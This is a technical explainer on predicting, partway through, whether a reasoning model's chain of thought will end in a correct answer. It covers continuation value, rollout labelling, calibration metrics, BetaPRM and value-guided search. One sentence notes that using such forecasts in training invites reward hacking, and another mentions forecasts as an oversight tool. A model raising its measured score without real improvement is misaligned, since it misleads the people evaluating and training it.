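# Predicting whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer before it is finished

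## What is being predicted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the model uses the text so far, including that token, to compute the next set of probabilities. Difficult mathematics questions now regularly take 128,000 tokens, according to *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

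A trace is the full reasoning a model produces in one attempt at a problem. Because each token is drawn at random, a second attempt gives a different trace, and on problems near the limit of the model's ability, some traces end in the right answer and some do not. A prefix is the problem plus the part of the trace generated so far. The forecasting task is to estimate from a prefix the chance that the final answer will be right, though that answer may still be thousands of tokens away.

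The most obvious reason to want such a forecast is to save computation. An operator who learns after 10,000 tokens that a trace will almost certainly end in a wrong answer can stop it there. A system can also respond to a low forecast by saying that it does not know, backtracking, or passing the question to a more capable model, as *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) suggests.

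Forecasts are also useful in training. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most reasoning models, usually rewards a trace only for its final answer, so it is unclear which steps earned the reward. A forecast at every prefix helps assign credit by showing where the chance of success rose or fell. Using these forecasts in training also invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score without improving what the designers wanted to measure.

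Prediction is also useful for oversight, where a warning has to come before the model acts. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) deals with vision-language-action policies, models that take in an observation, reason about it in words and then act. Its predictor, TRUST, estimates during the reasoning whether it will end correctly, and the system uses the estimate to steer what the model writes next.

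### The continuation value

Let $s$ be a prefix and $\pi$ the policy, that is, the reasoning model together with its sampling settings. Let the final label $Y$ be 1 if the trace ends in a correct answer and 0 if it does not. The continuation value is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = P(Y = 1 \mid s, \pi),$$

the probability that this policy, continuing from this prefix, ends with a correct answer. The name comes from Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Bachmann and colleagues call the same quantity the potential, and Park and colleagues the success probability.

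Nobody can compute V exactly for a real model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. A rollout is a new continuation that starts at the prefix and runs until the model finishes, and the rollout rate is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. Bachmann and colleagues use 128 rollouts per prefix, and Subhnil and colleagues use 4 to 16.

In this invented example, a weak model has to find r² + s², where r and s are the roots of x² − 5x + 3 = 0. The correct answer is 19. The table shows four successive prefixes of one trace, with 16 rollouts from each.

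| Prefix | What the trace has just added | Correct rollouts (of 16) | Rollout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The roots sum to 5 and multiply to 3 | 10 | 0.625 |
| 2 | r² + s² = (r + s)² − 2rs | 12 | 0.75 |
| 3 | = 25 + 2·3 (a sign error) | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 25 + 6 = 31, so the answer is 31 | 0 | 0 |

The rise from 10 successes to 12 could easily be chance, since each of those rates has a standard error of about 0.11 or 0.12. The fall from 12 to 3 is far too large to be chance. The 16 failures at prefix 4 don't establish that V is zero there, because a prefix with a true value of 0.1 would give no success in 16 about 19% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues therefore count a prefix as unrecoverable when neither it nor any later prefix in the trace has a rate above 0.1, so one lucky success in 16 doesn't make a prefix count as recoverable.

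This trace ends in 31, so its final label is 0, and all four of its prefixes get that label. But V at prefix 2, the probability of a correct final answer before the rest of the trace is sampled, is about 0.75. A forecast of 0.75 at that point was not a mistake, even though this trace ended in a wrong answer.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), which calls V the verdict, shows that V is a martingale, which means that under a fixed policy its current value equals the average of its next value over everything the model might write next. Suppose a quarter of the continuations from prefix 2 make the sign error, and V drops to 3/16. The other three quarters must then average 15/16, because ¼ × 3/16 + ¾ × 15/16 = ¾. An exact forecast therefore never drifts in a predictable direction, but it can swing widely along a single trace, even one that ends in a correct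 answer. Bachmann and colleagues looked only at traces that reached the right answer on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. They classed V as steadily rising in 36% of the traces from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 15% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

V depends on the policy as well as the text. The shortest prefix is the problem alone, which is the same text for every model, but V still differs between models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Park and colleagues report that a single attempt succeeds 23% of the time with Llama-3.2-1B and 80% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training changes the policy and therefore V, so a network that estimates V for a model in training needs continual retraining too. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, try to avoid this retraining by giving the estimator a record of the policy's past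 successes and failures as an input.

V also depends on the sampling settings. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, and add random noise to the later vectors so that continuations differ. They label only the prefix where the noise starts and those after it, because an earlier prefix would follow a policy that delays the noise, so its V would be different.

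### Three quantities that are not V

The validity of the latest step is a matter of logic or arithmetic and should not depend on who continues the trace. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes validity, a fixed fact about the present step, from V, a prediction about the future. In the invented example, the newest step at prefix 4, 25 + 6 = 31, is correct arithmetic, but V is close to zero. The newest step at prefix 3 is wrong, yet three of 16 rollouts correct the sign error and recover, and a policy that habitually rechecked its signs might recover nearly always. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of mismatch between validity and V as sources of error when researchers use rollout rates to judge steps.

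A valid step can even make a correct answer less likely. In one trace from Bachmann and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to a minimisation problem. The inequality holds, but the bound it gives is too loose to solve the problem, and V falls sharply because most continuations never abandon this approach.

Another possible target is whether an answer already stated in the trace is correct. Long traces often state several candidate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut traces into chunks that each contain one candidate, had a second model mark each candidate right or wrong, and trained a classifier to predict the mark. This target exists only once the trace has stated an answer, so in the invented example it is undefined until prefix 4, while V is defined at every prefix. A model can also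 abandon a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes an AIME problem on which a model has the correct count, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 tokens has decided that it overcounted and changed the answer to 198. Because this continuation failed, V at 4,000 tokens must have been below 1, even though the stated answer was correct.

The third quantity, and the easiest to mistake for V, is whether the model is ready to answer now. Researchers measure it with a forced answer, which means cutting the reasoning off after a prefix and making the model answer immediately. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) does this by appending a fixed sentence that announces a sudden solution and introduces the final answer. The chance that a forced answer is right can be higher or lower than V. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two traces with the same V,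 0.5, but with forced answers that are right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping therefore raises accuracy by 25 points on the first trace and lowers it by 25 on the second.

Zhou and colleagues also separated the two quantities by experiment. They took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was correct, and inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier mistake and supplied a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued reasoning instead, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The manipulation is artificial, but it shows that the two quantities are distinct, since readiness fell sharply while V hardly changed. In the same model, readiness exceeded V by only a small margin at points where the forced answer was correct. Across 379 such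 points, continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

### Kinds of predictor

A value model is a network trained to estimate V from the text of a prefix. In reinforcement learning it is called the critic, and the training algorithm uses its estimate as a baseline to determine whether an attempt did better than the policy usually does.

A probe is a small classifier whose input is the reasoning model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes at each token. Researchers train the probe without changing the reasoning model's weights.

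A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a trace, but papers use the term for two targets. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reserves it for models that score whether the step is correct, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score as V, the probability of a correct final answer given the prefix.

All of these compete with surface features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses that term for anything measurable without reading activations, such as answer length or token probabilities. Counts of backtracking words like "wait" are also surface features.

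### Measuring a predictor

A predictor can rank prefixes well by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer without estimating those probabilities accurately, and vice versa, so the two abilities are measured separately.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a predictor's scores order the cases. It is the probability that a random correct case scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two traces that end correctly score 0.9 and 0.6, and two that end wrongly score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct trace scores higher in three of the four possible correct-incorrect pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

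Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor is calibrated, then of all the prefixes to which it assigns 0.75, about three quarters end in a correct answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. One sorts the predictions into bins by size, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share that proved correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it:

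$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b \rvert.$$

The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. For the four traces above, it is (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.2²)/4 = 0.175. Lower values are better on both measures.

The next table compares that predictor, A, with two others on the same four traces. The numbers are again invented, and the ECE uses two bins, one for predictions below 0.5 and one for predictions of 0.5 or above.

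| Predictor | Scores, correct traces | Scores, incorrect traces | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.442 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.00 |

Predictor B orders the traces perfectly, but its probabilities are far too high, averaging 96% when half the traces fail. Predictor C is perfectly calibrated on this set but cannot distinguish one trace from another. Park and colleagues warn of this weakness in ECE, which a predictor can reduce to zero by always returning the average success rate.

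The Brier score penalises both faults, but its lowest achievable expected value is usually above zero. At prefix 2 of the running example, if V is exactly 0.75, a predictor that reports 0.75 still has an expected squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 against the final label, because the label is always 0 or 1. Its error against V itself would be zero. Some papers compute the score against final labels and others, including the one by Park and colleagues, compute it against rollout rates, so Brier scores from different papers are often not comparable.

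Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the forecast is used. Picking the best of several traces requires only their order, so a transformation that preserves the order, such as halving every score, changes neither the choice nor the AUROC, though it can ruin the calibration. Deciding how much computation to use requires accurate probabilities, and the PRMs that Park and colleagues tested mostly overestimated them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, reaching at least one correct answer with probability C takes log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. For C = 0.99, that is 4 attempts at p = 0.75 and 23 at p = 3/16. An operator at prefix 3 who trusts a forecast of 0.75 when the true probability is 3/16 will run 4 attempts, and 44% of the time none of them will be correct.

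## Collecting labels for unfinished reasoning

A predictor has to learn V from substitutes. One is the outcome of the trace the prefix came from, which takes no extra compute once the trace exists. The other is the outcomes of new rollouts from the prefix, which can take dozens of times as much compute as generating the trace.

### Copied final labels

To copy labels, a researcher samples complete traces from the policy, checks each final answer, and gives every prefix the final label of its trace. In the running example, prefix 2 gets a 0 even though V was about 0.75 there. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) trained value models this way in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*.

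That 0 is a noisy label but not a biased one. If the policy passed through prefix 2 many times, about three quarters of the traces would end correctly and give the prefix a 1. Let the predictor output f at a prefix with continuation value V. Averaged over all the traces that pass through the prefix, its squared error is

$$V(1-f)^2+(1-V)f^2=(f-V)^2+V(1-V).$$

Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f = V. The log loss, or cross-entropy, is −log f when the label is 1 and −log(1 − f) when it is 0, and its expected value is also smallest when f = V. Statisticians call a loss proper if forecasting the true probability always minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Yu and colleagues prove that f = V minimizes the expected loss for squared error, and Subhnil and colleagues prove it for every strictly proper loss.

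The proof by Subhnil and colleagues that the optimum equals V assumes that the predictor's input keeps all the information in the prefix that bears on the outcome. A probe that reads two layers at one token per step may well lose some of this information. If it does, its optimal prediction is the average of V over all the prefixes that produce the same input. For example, if prefixes 2 and 3 of the running example (V about 0.75 and 0.19) produced the same input and occurred equally often, the optimum would be 0.47 for both.

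The proof also assumes unlimited data. A prefix of several thousand tokens almost never occurs twice in a data set, so it has only one label, and a network that memorised the training set would return that 0 or 1. Copied labels therefore work only as far as the network generalises across similar prefixes. Every prefix of a trace also has the same label, so a thousand prefixes from one trace are evidence of only one success or failure. The number of traces and problems therefore matters more than the number of prefixes. Subhnil and colleagues used 144,000 traces on 35,854 problems for each model they studied.

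Yu and colleagues found the resulting scores good enough to guide a search. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of puzzles when it always wrote its most probable next token, and 78.7% when the value model chose which partial solutions to continue.

### Long traces and short ones

A trace with 40 steps supplies four times as many labelled prefixes as a trace with 10. If every prefix counts equally in the loss, long traces dominate training, and they often have a higher failure rate.

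Suppose, in another invented case, that half of all traces have 10 steps and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half have 40 steps and succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.55. A predictor that returns the same number for every prefix would learn to return (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3)/50 = 0.40, the success rate averaged over steps instead of traces. The usual remedy is to divide each trace's loss by its number of steps or tokens, so that every trace has the same total weight, which brings the prediction back to 0.55 in this example. *When Reasoning Helps Action* does this for TRUST.

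However, dividing by length introduces a new error for a predictor that reads the whole prefix. Suppose all these traces share a first step, where V is 0.55. Each trace contributes one copy of that prefix, so with equal weight per step the optimum there is already 0.55, as the proof by Subhnil and colleagues makes explicit. Dividing by length gives the short traces' labels four times the weight of the long traces' labels, which moves the optimum to 0.70.

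| Weighting | Optimum, same number everywhere | Optimum at the shared first step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step equal | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Every trace equal | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Weighting by a trace's final length moves the optimum away from V, because that length is unknown at the prefix and correlated with the outcome. A weight that depends only on the prefix, such as one that shrinks with position, reduces the influence of long traces without this error. The error is probably small for TRUST in driving, where the example traces are single sentences, but it could be large for a reasoning model whose traces run from 2,000 to 100,000 tokens.

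### Rollout labels

Early process reward models relied on people to judge each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts, borrowing from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to evaluate positions. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured it as follows:

1. Split the solution into steps.
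2. From the end of each step, have a model (the "completer") write N continuations through to a final answer.
3. Compare each answer with the known solution and count the successes, K.
4. Turn the count into a label.

The last step has two common versions. The soft label is the rollout rate, K/N. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. For the running example, with N = 16, the labels are:

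| Prefix | Copied final label | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 (sign error) | 0 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the soft label is an unbiased estimate of V. With N rollouts, a hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)^N, so a prefix with V = 0.1 gets a 1 about 57% of the time with 8 rollouts and 81% of the time with 16. More rollouts therefore make hard labels more lenient without making them more accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. With their strongest completer, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at N = 4, and agreement fell as N rose, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels. They still trained on hard labels, because these fit a standard language-modelling pipeline, and they found no substantial difference in how well the resulting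 models picked out correct solutions. That result is reassuring for ranking finished solutions but not for forecasting, because a predictor trained on hard labels at N = 16 would learn to output about 0.96 at prefix 3.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, measure the effect in VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a public data set of step-by-step answers to questions about images, with 16 rollouts per step. The average rollout rate is 0.857, but only 3.6% of steps get a hard label of 0. Many steps labelled 1 had only a few successes in 16. Training on the traces with the lowest average rates gave worse results than training on traces that mix clear successes with clear failures.

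Much of the later work on rollout labels tries to make them better measures of step validity, and some of its corrections are wrong for forecasting. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the completer's ability by dividing its success rate from a prefix by its success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and succeeds in 30% of rollouts from some prefix, the corrected label is 0.75. This may well be a fairer measure of the step, but V is still 0.3. Labels for forecasting should keep the dependence on the completer, and the completer should be the same policy that will write the traces when the forecaster is used.

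### Noise and cost

A rollout rate has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/N), so halving the standard error of 0.11 at prefix 2 would take 64 rollouts instead of 16. A copied label is in effect a single rollout, so its standard deviation at that prefix is 0.43.

A result of zero successes needs careful interpretation. When V is 0.31, eight failures in a row still happen 5% of the time, so 0 successes in 8 rules out only values above 0.31 at the usual 95% level. For 0 in 16, the limit is 0.17. Neither result is enough for an operator who wants to abandon traces with less than a 10% chance of success to identify an individual trace as one of them.

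Using 4 or 8 rollouts per prefix, Subhnil and colleagues found 815 failed traces that were recoverable up to some step but not after it. When they labelled traces again in a separate collection, with 8 or 16 rollouts per prefix, 84 of those traces changed category, 76 of them because no point was recoverable in the new rollouts, even the bare problem. One of each prefix's rollouts is greedy, meaning that the model always takes its most probable token, and the rest use random sampling. If random continuations succeed half the time, the success rate over 8 rollouts averages 0.56 when the greedy one succeeds and 0.44 when it fails, so it does not estimate V for either way of choosing tokens.

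A 10,000-token trace can be labeled at ten prefixes, spaced 1,000 tokens apart and starting with the bare problem. If rollouts end at about the same total length as the original, one rollout from each prefix requires generating 10,000 + 9,000 + … + 1,000 = 55,000 tokens.

| Labels | Extra tokens generated | Multiple of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0 | 0 |
| 8 rollouts at each prefix | 440,000 | 44 |
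| 16 rollouts at each prefix | 880,000 | 88 |
| 16 rollouts, each cut off at 4,096 tokens | 553,000 | 55 |

Subhnil and colleagues used the 4,096-token limit in the last row. The limit saves computation, but it counts a continuation as a failure if it would have taken 5,000 tokens to reach the correct answer. Where no answer key exists, labelling also requires a judgement of each completed trace. TRUST's training labels come from a vision-language model that judges whole traces, so copying each trace's label to its prefixes needs one judgement per trace, while running 16 rollouts from each of ten prefixes would need 160 more.

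The 880,000 tokens could instead generate 88 new traces on 88 new problems. A predictor would learn far more from these about which kinds of problem and argument tend to fail. But they would not allow a direct comparison between neighbouring prefixes, because every prefix of a trace gets the same copied label. In the running example, the fall from 12 successes to 3 locates the sign error, which copied zeros from that trace could not do.

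Running rollouts only on failed traces and copying the label 1 along successful ones saves computation, but it is a mistake for a forecaster because it biases the labels upward. If a prefix has V = 0.5, half the traces through it succeed and give it the label 1. The other half fail and give it a rollout rate that averages 0.5, so its mean label is 0.75. Ding and colleagues use this method with other savings and report good process reward models for 6% of the usual inference computation. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the same mixture of labels but weighted each rollout label by its number of rollouts. This reduces the bias considerably, bringing the mean label in the example down to about 0.56 if every prefix of the failed traces has eight rollouts. In predicting final correctness, their probe had an AUROC about 0.025 lower than one trained on copied labels, for both models they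 studied. The two probes also differed in attention mask (whether the probe can read later steps), step weighting and training schedule, so the labels may not be the reason.

Labelling fewer traces is safer. Li and colleagues matched the performance of the full VisualPRM400K-v1.1 data using only 10% of its traces. They favoured traces that mix right and wrong steps and whose right steps have high rollout rates. However, they tested how well the trained model detects wrong steps, and choosing traces by their labels changes the proportion of failures in the data. A predictor trained on such a subset could rank prefixes well but still need recalibrating before its outputs could be used as probabilities.

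### BetaPRM

A soft label of 0.75 can come from 3 successes in 4 attempts or 12 in 16, and the label doesn't show which. A standard PRM likewise returns one number with no indication of how reliable it is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, from May 2026, introduces BetaPRM, which trains on the counts of successes and attempts and returns two numbers for each prefix.

BetaPRM is a language model that reads the problem and the solution with a marker after each step. At the marker it computes scores for the words "Yes" and "No", and the share of probability on "Yes" is μ, its estimate of V. A small additional layer reads the same internal state and outputs a positive number κ, the concentration. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over values between 0 and 1, with parameters α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. The mean of this distribution is μ, and its standard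 deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}},$$

so a large κ amounts to a confident estimate. With μ = 0.75, σ is 0.19 when κ = 4 and 0.04 when κ = 100.

Training treats the rollouts as a two-stage draw, in which the success probability comes from the Beta distribution and then K successes in N come from a binomial with that probability. Averaging over the unknown probability gives the Beta-Binomial likelihood,

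$$p(K\mid N,\alpha,\beta)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the Beta function. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. The following table works it out for two predictions with μ = 0.75 and two possible results from 16 rollouts.

| κ | Probability of K = 12 | Loss | Probability of K = 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.094 | 2.4 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
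| 100 | 0.209 | 1.6 | 0.00002 | 11.0 |

Higher confidence (κ) brings a small reward when the estimate is right and a large penalty when it is badly wrong, so the model scores best by raising κ only where its estimates are usually accurate.

The standard method, cross-entropy against K/N, is the binomial log-likelihood divided by N, apart from a constant, and its optimum is already V. The paper presents the new likelihood as a way to avoid fitting noisy ratios, but sampling noise in K/N does not bias the target, though it can encourage overfitting in a finite data set. The new likelihood adds κ. Because the binomial part already accounts for the chance variation in 16 draws, κ measures how widely V varies among prefixes that the model cannot distinguish. It can be learned only from repeated rollouts. With N = 1, the likelihood of a success is μ and does not depend on κ, so copied labels cannot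 train it.

A second term in the loss, the regulariser, is 0.05 × |μ − K/N| × κ, averaged over prefixes. It penalises a high concentration κ where the estimate μ and the observed rate K/N disagree. Training blocks this term from changing μ, which would otherwise move towards the noisy ratio K/N. The term can only push κ down, and because K/N differs from μ by chance even when μ equals V, it makes the model somewhat less confident than the likelihood alone would. In the one ablation reported, removing the term lowered accuracy by an average of 1.02 percentage points.

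The training data are again VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which has 565,096 traces and 3.17 million labelled steps, with N = 16 rollouts per step, or about 51 million in total. According to the paper, this is the only known public data set for training PRMs that records the counts. Its traces average fewer than six steps of about 28 words each, so it is unclear whether the method carries over to traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

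The main test is best-of-16 selection, in which a model writes 16 solutions to each problem and the PRM picks one. BetaPRM picked a correct solution more often than a standard PRM trained on K/N, by 1.29, 1.46, 2.66 and 3.37 percentage points for the four base models tested, averaged over four benchmarks of visual mathematics and science problems. For the base model with the largest improvement, the gain over a single attempt rose from 4.6 points with the standard PRM to 8.0 with BetaPRM. Part of the improvement comes from a different selection rule. The standard PRM picks the solution with the highest average score, while BetaPRM also subtracts a penalty for the share of steps with a large σ, using a penalty and a threshold chosen from a small grid. The two PRMs were about equally good at detecting wrong steps. Neither test shows whether μ is better calibrated than an ordinary PRM score,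 which matters most for forecasting.

### Choosing a method

1. Copy final labels first, whatever the purpose. They come free with the traces, and later tests will need them. Read a sample of the traces marked wrong before training, because a grading error spreads to every prefix. Subhnil and colleagues found answers marked wrong for writing "true" where the key had "yes", and thousands more that the grader could not parse.
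2. If the aim is to predict final correctness or to rank traces, spend the rest of the budget on more problems and more traces. Weight steps equally if the predictor reads the whole prefix.
3. Buy rollouts if someone will act on the forecast partway through a trace, or wants to know where a trace went wrong. Draw the prefixes at random from successful and failed traces alike, continue them with the policy and sampling settings that will be in use, and store both K and N.
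4. For training, prefer many prefixes with 4 to 8 rollouts each, since the network averages out the noise. For a test set do the reverse. A standard error of 0.05 at V = 0.5 takes 100 rollouts, and showing that one prefix has a V below 0.05 takes 59 failures without a success.
5. To find the step where a trace became unrecoverable, search instead of labelling every prefix. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that narrows down the interval containing that step. It came within two steps of the labelled one in 80.4% of cases while using the rollouts from only 6.6 prefixes per trace, although they scored it against labels computed from the same rollouts.
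6. Train on soft labels and weight each prefix by its number of rollouts, so that a rate from 16 counts twice as much as a rate from 8. Add a concentration output like BetaPRM's only if the system will treat a confident 0.6 differently from an uncertain one.

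## Training a separate model to score the prefix

The most direct way to build a forecaster from these labels is to take a second language model and change its output. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Its last layer converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A value head is a small layer that converts the same hidden state into one number. In its simplest form, if h is the hidden state at the last token of prefix s, the forecast is

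$$\hat V(s)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training usually adjusts the rest of this second model as well.

A separate value model's hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so one pass over a finished 10,000-token trace gives 10,000 forecasts, none of which uses later text. The value model also needs only text from the policy, so it can score a policy whose weights and activations are private.

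### From verifiers to value models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wanted to pick the best of many finished solutions to grade-school math problems. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, to predict that label after every token. Its value head had only two parameters, which scale and shift the ordinary output layer's score for one reserved token. A 6-billion-parameter model whose verifier picked from 100 solutions did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

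Choosing between finished solutions requires only the score at the last token, so Cobbe and colleagues also tried a verifier that predicts only there. The verifier that predicts at every token learned more slowly but ended up more accurate. The last-token verifier reached a similar level once they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation, so the earlier predictions may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting. A small verifier with a large generator did much better than a large verifier with a small generator, and Cobbe and colleagues inferred that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics".

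Yu and colleagues used the early forecasts in their Game of 24 search, which samples several next steps and extends only the partial solutions with the highest forecasts. The search solved 78.7% of puzzles. A majority vote over 100 complete attempts solved only 11.7%, since voting can't help much when nearly every attempt goes wrong at the first step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead trained a PRM on whether each step is valid. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the training labels stop at the first mistake. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. A perfect PRM of this kind would score the running example as follows.

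| Prefix | Perfect validity score | Rollout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 (sign error) | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The validity score starts at 1 however hard the problem is, and can only fall. If a later step corrected the sign error, V would rise towards 1 while the product stayed at 0. The product is therefore a poor forecast for reasoning models, which often correct their own mistakes.

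The PRM works well on finished solutions. On 234 recent examination questions, with 100 solutions to each, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final labels and 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM and the final-label model had different training sets, but Lightman and colleagues found the same ordering in smaller models trained on identical solutions, with the large PRM supplying the step labels. Work on step validity has since moved towards proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and trains a verifier that reads only the ordinary-language text.

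### Value-Guided Search

A single trace from a reasoning model can contain hundreds of line breaks, many of them in the middle of a thought, so it has no obvious steps to label. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, dispensed with steps. They trained a value model of 1.5 billion parameters as follows:

1. Take 94,000 mathematics problems from a public collection and remove those that a program cannot grade reliably, such as multiple-choice questions. About 50,000 remain.
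2. Sample 14 traces per problem from four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.
3. Cut each trace at four random points, and have the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from each cut to the end. This gives 56 rollouts per problem.
4. Mark each rollout correct, incorrect or incomplete, where incomplete means that it ran past the limit of 16,384 tokens.
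5. Discard the problems on which all 56 rollouts failed, about 10% of them. This leaves 2.5 million rollouts on 45,000 problems.
6. Train the value model to predict the class of each rollout after every one of its tokens. The forecast is the probability it gives to "correct".

Each cut gets a single rollout, and every token in that rollout gets the same label. The larger models supply varied prefixes, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model writes all the continuations, so the target is V for that one policy. Training took a day on 128 GPUs.

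Wang and colleagues state that the optimal classifier would return V exactly. However, their loss divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which shifts the optimum away from V, as with the traces of unequal length discussed earlier. Suppose half the rollouts from a prefix reach the right answer in 4,000 tokens and the rest hit the limit at 12,000. V is 0.5, but the optimum at that prefix is 0.75 because the short rollouts have three times the weight. Discarding the unsolved problems also raises the forecasts. These biases matter less for a search that only compares candidates on the same problem, but the output needs recalibrating before anyone uses it as a probability.

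The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 256, it holds 128 partial traces, generates two possible next blocks for each, scores all 256 results and keeps half, favoring those with higher scores. The traces are complete after at most four blocks, and the search then chooses the answer by a vote in which each trace is weighted by its final score. For larger budgets, Wang and colleagues split the search into independent parts to keep the traces varied.

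The test set was 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT. The table gives average accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a budget of 256. (The abstract attributes the 45.7% to a budget of 64.)

| Scorer | Weighted vote | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference model, 1.5B, same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
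| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A single attempt scores 19.4%, and an unweighted majority vote over 256 attempts scores 39.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from voting, which needs no predictor. Weighting the votes by the value model's scores adds 3.5 points, and the search adds another 2.5, or three problems out of 120. When Wang and colleagues kept the final vote but chose the blocks at random, accuracy fell at every budget, which is better evidence that the mid-trace forecasts are informative.

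The comparison with the two PRMs is less informative because both were trained on much shorter solutions. The preference model is a fairer comparison because it was trained on pairs drawn from the same data to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trails by 3.4 points in the search.

Some of the gain may come from avoiding traces that hit the length limit. As many as half of the policy's unguided traces did so, and the search cut the average length from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. A scoring model that detected rambling would improve accuracy here even if it detected no mathematical errors. In one published example, a rejected continuation still scored 0.337 even though it was based on a misreading of the problem from its opening lines.

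The same value model helped a 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 56.4% with search and 50.5% with majority voting. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, search led by only 61.0% to 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 it trailed voting by 59.6% to 67.0%. One would expect this if the forecasts estimate V for a weaker policy.

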